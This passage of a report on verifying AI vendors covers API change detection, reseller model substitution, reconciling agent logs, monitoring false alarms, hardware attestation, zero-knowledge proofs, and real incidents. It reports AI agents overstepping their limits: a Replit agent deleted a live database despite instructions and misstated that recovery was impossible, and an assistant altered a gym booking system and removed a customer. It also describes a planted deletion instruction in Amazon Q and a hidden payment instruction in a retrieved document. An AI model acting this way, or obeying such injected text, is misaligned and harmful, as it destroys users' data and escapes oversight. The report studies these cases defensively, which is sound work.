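Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a cheap test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first word, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the words disappears. The procedure has three steps:

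1. Send many short random prompts three times each, and keep five that produce more than one first word.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to record how often each word appears.
3. Every day, send each one three times and compare the results with the record.

A single tied prompt would, by chance, give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over the five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log directly confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a model developed by Mistral to an entirely different model.

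This test reached an AUROC of 0.9 on models that the researchers had altered themselves, and it cost $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at a similar cost. The first test doesn't work everywhere, because it needs tied prompts, which the researchers found at only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

### Resellers and partial substitution

Model substitution seems to be common in at least one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The researchers used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with a library of known models. Eleven of 24 endpoints (46%) from three resellers failed this test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for instance, gave answers closer to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

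The researchers also checked their methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At these error rates, fingerprinting mistakes could explain only a small part of the 46%. But the resellers all operated outside official channels, so the figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary vendors substitute models.

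A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced how much the model could reason before answering. A customer should therefore also test the model repeatedly with a fixed set of questions from its own work.

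A vendor could make substitution harder to spot by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The customer needs its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each of the vendor's answers is. Honest vendors may use different settings, but these tend to shift the improbability of all the answers together. The test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that still look improbable.

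When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution. The company was testing its own product. It also found that two older tests detected none of these substitutions, but it used its own adaptations of those tests.

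A dishonest vendor could also recognize test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognizable patterns for this reason. The single-letter prompt "x" is easy to recognize, so it suits a customer worried about unannounced updates better than one that suspects fraud.

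### What a detected change can mean

A positive result shows that the answers changed between two dates, but not why. Fine-tuning, quantization, a new system prompt, different chips and a newly installed backdoor could all trigger the same alarm. The cause can also be an accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

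When testing a finished application, the customer should use an account with no documents or history, as in a canary test, and avoid questions whose answers depend on the date.

A change test also can't detect poisoning that happened before the customer collected its first answers, since both sets of answers would come from the poisoned model. It might detect later tampering. Chauvin and colleagues' text-only test had an AUROC of 0.87 for models after a single step of fine-tuning, and installing a backdoor usually takes many more steps. However, they tested ordinary fine-tuning rather than backdoors. An alarm wouldn't reveal the trigger, but the customer would know which two versions to ask the vendor about.

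### Matching three records of an action

Unauthorized actions leave more direct evidence than changes in a model. The customer can compare three records, much as an accountant reconciles invoices with a bank statement:

- the authority granted to the agent, including any approval for the particular action
- the agent's log of tool calls, with the details it sent
- the log of the system that received the call

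Suppose the financial firm's assistant may place trades of up to £5,000, each with an adviser's approval. The records could agree or disagree in several ways:

| Approved | Agent's log | Trading system's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | Normal trade |
| £2,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | The agent exceeded its authority |
| £2,000 | £2,000 | £20,000 | The order changed after the agent sent it, or one log is wrong |
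| Nothing | Nothing | £2,000 | Someone else used the agent's credential, or the agent's log is incomplete |
| £2,000 | £2,000, twice | £2,000, twice | The agent repeated the call, perhaps after an error message |

Matching is much easier if every approval has a reference number that appears in both logs. Otherwise the firm has to match entries by time and amount, which fails when two clients place the same order in the same minute.

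The authority also has to be specific enough to compare with an action. A list of permitted products and a spending limit is enough to determine whether a £20,000 trade was allowed, but an instruction like "help clients invest" is not. Even then, reconciliation can't detect a harmful action that everybody approved. If the fraudulent product is on the permitted list and an adviser approves the purchase, the three records will match. Bad advice that the client acts on elsewhere won't appear in the trading system.

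### When a record is missing or incomplete

If the vendor keeps the agent's log, the firm can still compare its approvals with the trading system. The firm would find the £20,000 trade, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had asked for £20,000 or something had altered the order later. Getting the log from the vendor may take weeks, and the vendor may have deleted it by then. Regularly exporting the log to the customer's storage avoids that delay. When the agent is part of the software it acts on, such as an assistant inside a personnel system, the vendor may hold both logs, and the customer has only its record of what it allowed.

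Agents that share a credential, such as a password or service account, cause two problems. If ten agents log in to the payment system as "finance-service", the customer can't tell from its log which of them made a payment, and can't cut off a faulty agent without stopping the other nine. Giving each agent a separate identity solves both problems, especially if the log also records the employee who gave it the task.

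Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives, and 21% said their organizations used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions to control agents' access. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, and 45% were confident that they could authorize what individual agents do. Of those surveyed, 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, while 5% could not identify or stop one at all. Okta sells software for managing agents' identities, so it benefits from worrying answers. Like the earlier surveys of customers, this one doesn't show how many unauthorized actions these organizations catch.

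If a log leaves out the text the agent retrieved, the customer can see what the agent did but not what prompted it. Suppose an agent pays a false invoice because a document in its store contained the hidden instruction "pay this supplier immediately". The logs would show the user's request and the payment, and the agent would appear to have acted on its own. The customer needs the log to include the retrieved passage or a reference to a saved version of the document. Keeping the text means storing more confidential data, so the customer should restrict who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them.

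### Permissions, approvals and decoys

Limited permissions prevent some unauthorized actions and make others easier to notice. If an agent that only needs to read invoices tries to change a supplier's bank details, the accounting system blocks and logs the attempt. Because the agent's task doesn't require this change, even one blocked attempt deserves attention. Payment limits need to cover the daily total as well as each payment, because an agent limited to £1,000 per payment could still make 50 payments of £900.

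An approval is useful evidence only if it records what the employee saw. Approval for a payment should cover the exact recipient and amount, expire quickly, and work only once. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one payment and use it for another. Approvals also become less meaningful as their number grows. An employee who approves 300 requests an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, and the log doesn't show whether the employee read them.

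Customers can also plant decoys, which are invented clients, files or passwords that no legitimate task requires. Opening one triggers an alarm. Decoys reveal access to a customer's files, whereas canaries reveal training on them. If 1% of client records are decoys, an agent that copies 100 records at random has a 63% chance of opening at least one, and an agent that copies 300 has a 95% chance. Decoys won't detect a single payment to the wrong supplier. They can also cause false alarms when a backup program or a broad but legitimate search opens them, so the customer has to exclude routine programs from the alarm and check what else the agent was doing.

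### Why most alarms can be false

Large deployments produce more log entries than people can read, so customers may use fixed rules or another AI model to flag suspicious ones. Even very accurate rules or models can produce mostly false alarms, because unauthorized actions are rare.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, and 10 of them are unauthorized. An automated reviewer flags 99% of the unauthorized actions and 0.1% of the legitimate ones:

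- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 = about 1%

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 84 hours a month to find 10 unauthorized actions. They may also start dismissing alarms without checking them, since 99 out of 100 are false.

The company could try to improve the reviewer in several ways:

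| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flag 100% of unauthorized actions | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Cut the false positive rate to 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Review only the 10,000 payments, which include 8 of the 10 unauthorized actions | 7.9 | 10 | 44% |
| Add a second check that keeps 95% of real alarms and 1% of false ones | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |

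The workload depends heavily on the number of false alarms and hardly at all on whether the last 1% of unauthorized actions are caught. Reviewing only payments is probably the easiest improvement, but it would miss the two unauthorized actions that weren't payments. The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two AI models that both classify month-end payments as suspicious would flag the same legitimate transactions.

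A much larger share of alarms is real when an agent goes wrong repeatedly. If 1 in 200 actions were unauthorized, the original reviewer would produce 4,950 real alarms and 995 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be real. Automated review is therefore better suited to finding a persistent fault than a single bad payment.

The 99% in a vendor's brochure may not apply to a customer's own logs. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when one AI model checks another, and the customer can do some of that auditing itself. It could plant 100 harmless violations on a test account and count how many the reviewer flags. If the reviewer flags 90, its catch rate for violations of that kind is about 90%, give or take 6 percentage points. The customer learns little about kinds of violation it didn't think to plant.

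### What to collect first after an incident

Once a customer finds an unauthorized action, it has to preserve the evidence before it disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, as investigators already do with ordinary computers, and propose this order for AI systems:

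| Order | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | New data may overwrite it within a single request |
| 2 | Full text the model received, including retrieved passages | Usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it |
| 3 | Tool calls and network traffic in transit | Disappear unless a recording was running |
| 4 | Memory of the servers running the agent | Recoverable in principle, but hard to interpret |
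| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6 | Document store | Changes as people add and remove files |
| 7 | Saved records of the agent's actions and memory | Recoverable if the agent's software kept them |
| 8 | Model weights | Stable, but usually only the vendor has them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Most stable, but usually with the original developer |

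By the time most customers notice anything wrong, it is too late to save the first three. Whether the financial firm can recover the text that led to the unauthorized trade depends on what it chose to log weeks earlier. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should help somewhat once the postponed high-risk duties apply.

The firm also has to stop the agent without destroying evidence. Shutting it down immediately could erase the server's memory, so the firm should first disable the agent's trading credential, which prevents further trades and gives staff time to export the logs. The firm should then copy the document store, settings and reported model version, and ask the vendor to keep its own logs and the model weights. It should also hash each file and record who handled it, in case anyone disputes the evidence.

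During analysis, investigators compare possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the possibility, which investigators might overlook, that a model can produce a harmful result while working as designed, without any attack. The final report should give a separate level of confidence for each claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present this procedure as a starting point and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

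### Replaying an incident after an update

Investigators can look for the cause of an unauthorized trade by giving the agent the same inputs again and checking whether it repeats the trade. Randomness alone makes this difficult. If the saved inputs lead to the trade 1 time in 20, 60 replays still have about a 5% chance of missing it.

More replays don't help if the vendor has changed the model. Suppose the trade happened in April, the vendor updated the model in May, and the firm runs 60 replays in June without seeing the mistake. The update may have removed the fault, or the fault may never have been in the model. If the mistake recurs, the updated model responds badly to those inputs, but the old one may have failed for a different reason. A changed document store causes the same uncertainty, although the firm can avoid this by keeping a copy of the store.

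Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed action to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. A version number in the vendor's log is weaker evidence, because the vendor could change the model without changing the number. Hardware attestation may be able to prove part of this link, but the vendor has to set it up before the incident.

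A customer without attestation can still use its change tests. If the firm has saved answers to the same test prompts every day since January, it can compare April's answers with June's. If they clearly differ, the firm has reason not to rely on the June replays. If they match, the replays are more informative, though the test could have missed a small change.

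## Technical proofs that a vendor can supply

Change tests may suggest that April's model differed from June's, but the financial firm can't use them to determine which model placed the unauthorized trade. The vendor may know, and it can sometimes prove what it knows without handing over the model or the training data. Each proof covers one narrow claim, such as that a file is unchanged or that a particular model produced a particular answer, so a vendor could prove several claims and still be misusing the customer's data.

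### Signed model files

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each of its files, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If everything matches, the list came from somebody who holds the key, and nobody has altered the files since. This takes little computation, because the computer only has to read the files once.

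The customer still has to trust the developer to guard the signing key and to have signed a sound model. Like a plain hash, a signature reveals only tampering that happens after it is created, so a developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

The check also requires the files. A customer that runs an open model on rented computers has them, but the buyer of a finished application can't hash a file on the vendor's servers, so it has to trust the vendor's claim that the signed version is the one running.

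### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software components in a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned text, a customer with bills of materials for 40 AI products can search them all for that dataset instead of writing to each vendor.

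A signed bill of materials proves that the vendor declared the listed components on a certain date. The list's completeness depends on how honest and well informed the vendor and its suppliers are. A bill compiled from developers' disclosures would have the same gaps that Hong and colleagues encountered. An entry such as "support transcripts, 2025" might alert a customer to possible data misuse without revealing whose transcripts they were.

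### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a customer check software that runs on somebody else's computer. It needs a processor designed for the purpose, and typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the vendor starts the service, the processor hashes the code it loads, and that code hashes the model's weights.
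3. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs it together with the hashes, so the vendor can't reuse an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
5. The customer encrypts its data so that only the measured program can read it.

The customer can get the expected hash of the weights from the developer's signed list. For the code, someone the customer trusts has to read the source and work out what its hash should be. Without that review, the customer learns only that the vendor's program hasn't changed, not what it does.

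Attestation is much more useful against data misuse when someone has reviewed the attested program. If the reviewed program deletes each document after answering and has no way to send it elsewhere, the vendor can't train on documents that only this program can read. This can prevent misuse, while the other methods in this report mostly detect it afterwards. It doesn't cover copies that the customer sent another way, such as by email to the vendor's support staff.

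The slowdown is usually modest, often a few per cent for a large language model. The main drawback is the trust that attestation requires. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer must rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Attestation also ties the vendor to particular chips.

In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on such processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to the connection between a processor and its memory, and in some cases recovered signing keys. With a stolen key, an attacker can issue a valid report about a program that isn't running. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

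That limit is reasonable if the customer fears a remote hacker, but less so if the customer suspects the vendor, which may have the server in its own building. Attestation is more convincing when an independent cloud company houses the machines and has no reason to help the vendor cheat.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a specific model produced a specific answer, without revealing the model and without relying on a chip maker. In outline, the vendor and customer do the following:

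1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The vendor runs the model on the customer's input and records the intermediate results.
3. It encodes those results as polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if every step of the calculation was correct.
4. The customer picks random points, and the vendor shows that the equations hold there. (In practice, a hash function usually picks the points, so the customer needn't be online.)

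A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the customer picks from 2¹²⁴ numbers, a false calculation has less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing. The customer has to trust standard cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the vendor.

Producing these proofs used to take far too long for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor for a model with 32 billion parameters and a much longer text of 4,096 tokens. Producing the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor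 core.

Proofs of this kind need exact whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary language models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary with the chip and with how many requests the server handles together. Sable therefore proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. In one test, this version picked the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models did better, scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and arithmetic tests. If the vendor proves the whole-number version but serves the original, the proof does not cover the model the customer uses.

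Sable also doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system currently suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 processor, in passages of 1,024 tokens.

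By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. It doesn't check the random sampling that varies a model's wording, and it accepts a reply the vendor cut short as a complete, shorter one. Solberg built a competing system, so customers should compare this account with Anthropic's own.

Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random samples of the calculation the vendor ran, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a vendor could skip just under half the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

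None of these systems would expose a backdoor. If the committed model approves fraudulent loans when it receives a trigger, the vendor can still produce a valid proof that the model approved such a loan.

Technical proofs could help considerably with unauthorized actions. Sable fixes the random choices in advance with a seed that depends on a number from the customer, so the same input always gives the same reply. If the financial firm's vendor served such a model and kept the input and seed, it could prove in June whether April's model had written the order for the trade. The firm would no longer need to replay the incident 60 times and interpret the results. It would still need to check its own records to find out whether anyone had authorized the trade.

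### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A vendor can also prove how well its model did on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the vendor commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the vendor can't train the model to pass. The vendor then proves the model's loss, or another agreed score, on those texts. The proof hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture.

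The researchers estimate that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They added up separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial numbers, and didn't time a complete proof of a real model. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the vendor does this only once.

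Liang and colleagues suggest proving a model's loss on a single disputed text as a sign of memorization. A customer that planted a canary could use such a proof to learn the loss, which most finished products don't reveal. Ranking the real canary among 100 candidates would take about 83 minutes for one of the smaller models, at 50 seconds per candidate. The customer would also need evidence, perhaps from attestation, that the committed model is the one in service.

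### Proving how a vendor trained a model

A vendor can in principle prove facts about its training data and model weights without disclosing them. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built ZkAudit to do this (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). The vendor makes a cryptographic commitment to every training example, then proves that each update to the weights followed from those examples. An auditor can then ask about the data or the weights, and the vendor proves that its answer is correct.

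In one audit, the researchers checked whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, excluding the proof of training, which is more expensive. For an image model with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one update on one photograph took up to 328 seconds. At that rate, one pass through the collection would take about 93 hours on one machine. Checking each proof takes about 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated the cost of proving complete training runs and did not produce all the proofs.

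*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than answering, partly because training runs for so long and each step depends on the last. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needs 882 seconds to prove each training step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is far smaller than a language model. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take about six months.

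Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used spot checks instead. They tested them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps. The procedure has five steps:

1. The vendor hashes its dataset and uses the result to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. It saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training.
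3. It gives an auditor the data, the code and all the saved copies.
4. The auditor samples items from each interval and checks whether the model suddenly got better at predicting them, as models do with text they have just learned from.
5. The auditor retrains a few intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

With a 1% sample of the data, the checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any retraining. The auditor sees everything, so the vendor has to trust it with trade secrets, and the customer has to trust it to report honestly.

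Undeclared data is harder to catch than missing data because the auditor doesn't know which items to look for. Retraining can reveal it, but only if the auditor retrains the interval in which the vendor used it. If a vendor hid files in one of 18 intervals and the auditor retrained three at random, the chance of picking that interval would be 1 in 6. A large jump in the weights may show where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including copyrighted works and the data for a backdoor.

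*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes such checks more frequent with a program that signs a record of every training step, including a fingerprint of the data and the weights. The program also reruns a random 1% of steps. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19%.

If a vendor hid undeclared data in 300 steps, the program would have about a 95% chance of rerunning at least one of them, but the chance would be 1% if the vendor hid a customer's contract in just one step. The practical version also assumes that the vendor can't forge or alter the signing program, which runs on the vendor's own computers and whose only protection is deliberately scrambled code.

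None of these methods detects poison in the data a vendor declares, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning.

### Why it is harder to prove that data was left out

A vendor can prove that it trained on a file by showing a single training step that used it, but to prove that it didn't, the vendor must account for every step.

A model's finished weights can't prove which data it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no items in common can produce practically identical weights. A vendor could therefore train on a customer's files and later present a false training record that omits them. Kong and colleagues produced such false records for small image models. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a vendor might be tempted to do this because removing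 somebody's data properly may require retraining the model from scratch, and altering the record could be much cheaper.

Fixing the data and its order before training makes this kind of forgery much harder. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, removing one file from the record changes the order of all the others, so the record no longer matches the saved weights. ZkAudit goes further by proving every update to the weights. Liu and Sharma offer a way for an outsider with the finished weights to check whether a text was in the training data, but not for models that customers can reach only through an interface.

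Even a perfect record covers only one model. The vendor may have used the files to train another model, or the developer of the base model may have received them from someone else. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a model is tied to an approved dataset, but such a proof alone wouldn't show that the vendor used no other data.

A statistical test may help where no record exists. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models rank the probabilities they assign to a dataset's words. Two models that have never seen the dataset tend to agree more closely than a pair in which one has trained on it. For a customer's private files, the comparison model could be an open model released before the files existed. The researchers report no false positives in their experiments, but the test needs the suspect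 model's probabilities and applies to whole datasets. A vendor could offer the result as evidence, but not as proof.

### What vendors can offer in 2026

| Method | Data misuse | Poisoning | Unauthorized actions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | No help | Reveals changes after signing | Identifies the approved version | In commercial use |
| AI bill of materials | Lists declared sources | Finds products with a known bad component | Little help | In commercial use |
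| Hardware attestation | Can show that the program keeps no data | Reveals a swapped model | Links an action to the software that ran | In commercial use |
| Proof of an answer | No help | Reveals a swapped model | Shows whether the model wrote the order | First products |
| Proof of a test score | Could support a canary test | Finds only faults that the test triggers | Little help | Research |
| Proof of training data | Can show whether a file was in the record | Can reveal undeclared data | No help | Research |

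Large cloud companies already rent out servers with attestation, so a vendor could adopt it without building its own hardware. Proofs of answers are only starting to reach the market. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a startup with $20 million in funding. Attestable's published speeds were early results from a single processor, and its system could handle texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. Lagrange (2025) says its DeepProve system proved complete answers from large language models in 2025. Both companies are selling the technology, so a customer should ask for a demonstration on the model it intends to buy.

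Proofs of training data are further from commercial use, and most require the vendor to prepare before training starts. A vendor that didn't save intermediate weights or commit to a dataset can't produce such a proof later, so a customer that wants one for a future model has to ask before training begins.

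## How actual incidents came to light

People learned of the following incidents because a journalist asked questions, a database was suddenly empty, a computer ran out of memory or a vendor sent an e-mail. No membership test, backdoor scanner or cryptographic proof revealed any of them. There are too few cases to estimate how often vendors misuse data or lose control of agents, but they show who was in a position to notice and how much the affected organization could confirm for itself.

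### Models that companies had to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required several companies to delete AI models as well as the data used to build them. It can demand internal documents, so it can learn much more than a customer can about how a company trained its models.

One of these companies, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In May 2019, NBC News reported that Everalbum was using its users' photos to train face-recognition software that it sold to other organizations, and the company confirmed this. In January 2021, the FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition in the app and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. According to the FTC, Everalbum started building training sets from users' photos in September 2017, about 20 months before the NBC report.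 The settlement required the company to delete the models it developed with those photos.

Users could not have learned from the app that Everalbum had trained a model on their photos, because a stored photo looks the same either way. Even the remedy depended partly on trust, since the order required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. It alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that until January 2018 Ring had used videos to train algorithms without properly telling customers or getting their consent. One employee watched thousands of recordings of women over several months in 2017, until a colleague noticed. According to the FTC, Ring could not work out how many other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored who opened the videos.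 Even if Ring had been honest, it could not have reliably told customers whether their videos had been misused. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from the videos, but it denied breaking the law.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. Everalbum admitted training on users' photos, so that part is practically proven, but the claim that it deceived people remained an allegation. The FTC's claims against Ring are also allegations, though they are detailed and the agency had seen internal records.

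### A plan that customers stopped in four days

HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep records of their contacts and sales. On 1 July 2026 it published new terms for a fecalled Contact Discovery, which would draw on contact details pooled from its customers' accounts. The pool would include names, job titles, employers, work e-mail addresses and signals of whether an address still worked (PPC Land, 2026). Notes, deals and call recordings would not be pooled. HubSpot included every customer by default, according to TNW's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data*. Customers protested, and some said they would switch to another vendor. HubSpot withdrew the terms on 5 July, a month before the planned launch.

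HubSpot had announced its plan and written terms that allowed it, so this was a permitted but unwelcome use of data rather than misuse. TNW mentions similar disputes over Zoom's terms in 2023 and Slack's in 2024. Customers reacted within days because a public document described the plan in advance. They would have had no such document to alert them if a vendor had trained on their records without announcing it.

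Even here, customers could see whether a setting was on or off, but they couldn't verify what it did with their data on HubSpot's servers. HubSpot had one setting for training its AI models and another for pooling contact details. PPC Land describes a customer who asked on HubSpot's forum whether switching off the first would keep its contacts out of the pool, and whether opting out would affect details it had already contributed. A moderator marked the thread as solved because the terms no longer applied, without answering either question. CX Today's *We Made a Mistake* reports that after HubSpot withdrew the terms, another customer asked whether it was still collecting work e-mail addresses from one account to enrich others.

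It is also unclear how quickly customers noticed. In TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, Andy Frawley writes that HubSpot updated the terms that made the plan possible nearly two years before most customers heard about them. Frawley runs Data Axle, a marketing-data company, so he has an interest in how people see HubSpot's approach. PPC Land, however, dates the disputed changes to 1 July. If Frawley is right, customers overlooked the permission for nearly two years before an announcement drew a reaction in four days.

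The July update also added three subcontractors that handle customers' data. According to PPC Land, HubSpot's retraction dealt only with the pooling plan. A customer that read only the retraction could have missed the new subcontractors.

### Tampered software around a model

In July 2025, someone outside Amazon added a hidden instruction to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version on 17 July. The incident became public six days later, after security researchers had warned about it and the person responsible had contacted the news site 404 Media. Amazon said that a mistake in the added code had stopped the instruction from running, and it released a clean version.

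Customers could check this case themselves because the extension was on their own computers, its source code was public, and the version number showed whether a programmer had installed the altered release. Yet it took almost a week for the public to learn of the problem, even though nearly a million people had installed the extension.

An attack in March 2026 came to light much faster, largely by luck. Attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a software package that lets programs use language models from many companies. These versions stole passwords and access keys. A developer investigated after his computer ran out of memory, apparently because of a mistake in the malicious code. The public package library withdrew both versions within hours.

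Customers who had installed LiteLLM themselves could check the version and replace any keys it might have exposed. If a vendor ran the package on its own servers, customers had to wait for the vendor to tell them it used LiteLLM, unless they had a bill of materials to search.

A third case, from May 2026, involved a fake OpenAI page on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the page delivered a password-stealing program to 244,000 users, and that Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. That number may overstate how many people were affected, since people who open or download a page do not necessarily run the program on it. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* points out that researchers reasonably assumed a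 page under OpenAI's name came from OpenAI. A signature on the files would have helped anyone who checked it.

In all of these incidents, the attackers changed or imitated the software around a model and left its training data and weights alone, so none involved a poisoned model. Amazon Q's model would have behaved normally through a clean extension, and uninstalling the bad version removed the problem. An expert can also point to the lines that make code malicious, but a poisoned model has no such lines, and every clean application that uses it inherits the fault.

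### What a confirmed poisoning case would require

An investigator trying to confirm that a poisoned commercial model had harmed a customer would have to show that the model misbehaved under certain conditions, that somebody had planted this behaviour, and that it caused the harm. The customer usually sees only the harm and may take it for an ordinary mistake. Even a customer that suspected sabotage would normally have only black-box access to the model, which was of little use in the secret-loyalty experiments. The vendor might find the poison and repair the model without telling anybody.

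An absence of published cases would be weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. If poisoned models had harmed ten customers, and each case had a 5% chance of being confirmed and published, there would still be about a 60% chance of no published cases. If no models had been poisoned, that chance would be 100%, so finding no published cases would favour this explanation by less than two to one.

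### A customer's own agent

Unauthorized actions are easier to notice when they happen in the customer's own systems. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

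Lemkin found out almost immediately, because the records were missing and the agent admitted deleting them when he questioned it. He could show that the deletion was unauthorized because his instructions were in the chat history. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. The public knows about the case mainly because Lemkin described it online as it happened, whereas a company that recovered its data the same day might have chosen not to disclose it.

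An agent can also exceed its authority in someone else's system. Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. The user knew that the assistant was at work and what it had been asked to do, but the gym had given it no instructions and the removed customer had no dealings with it.

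### The Medicare portal

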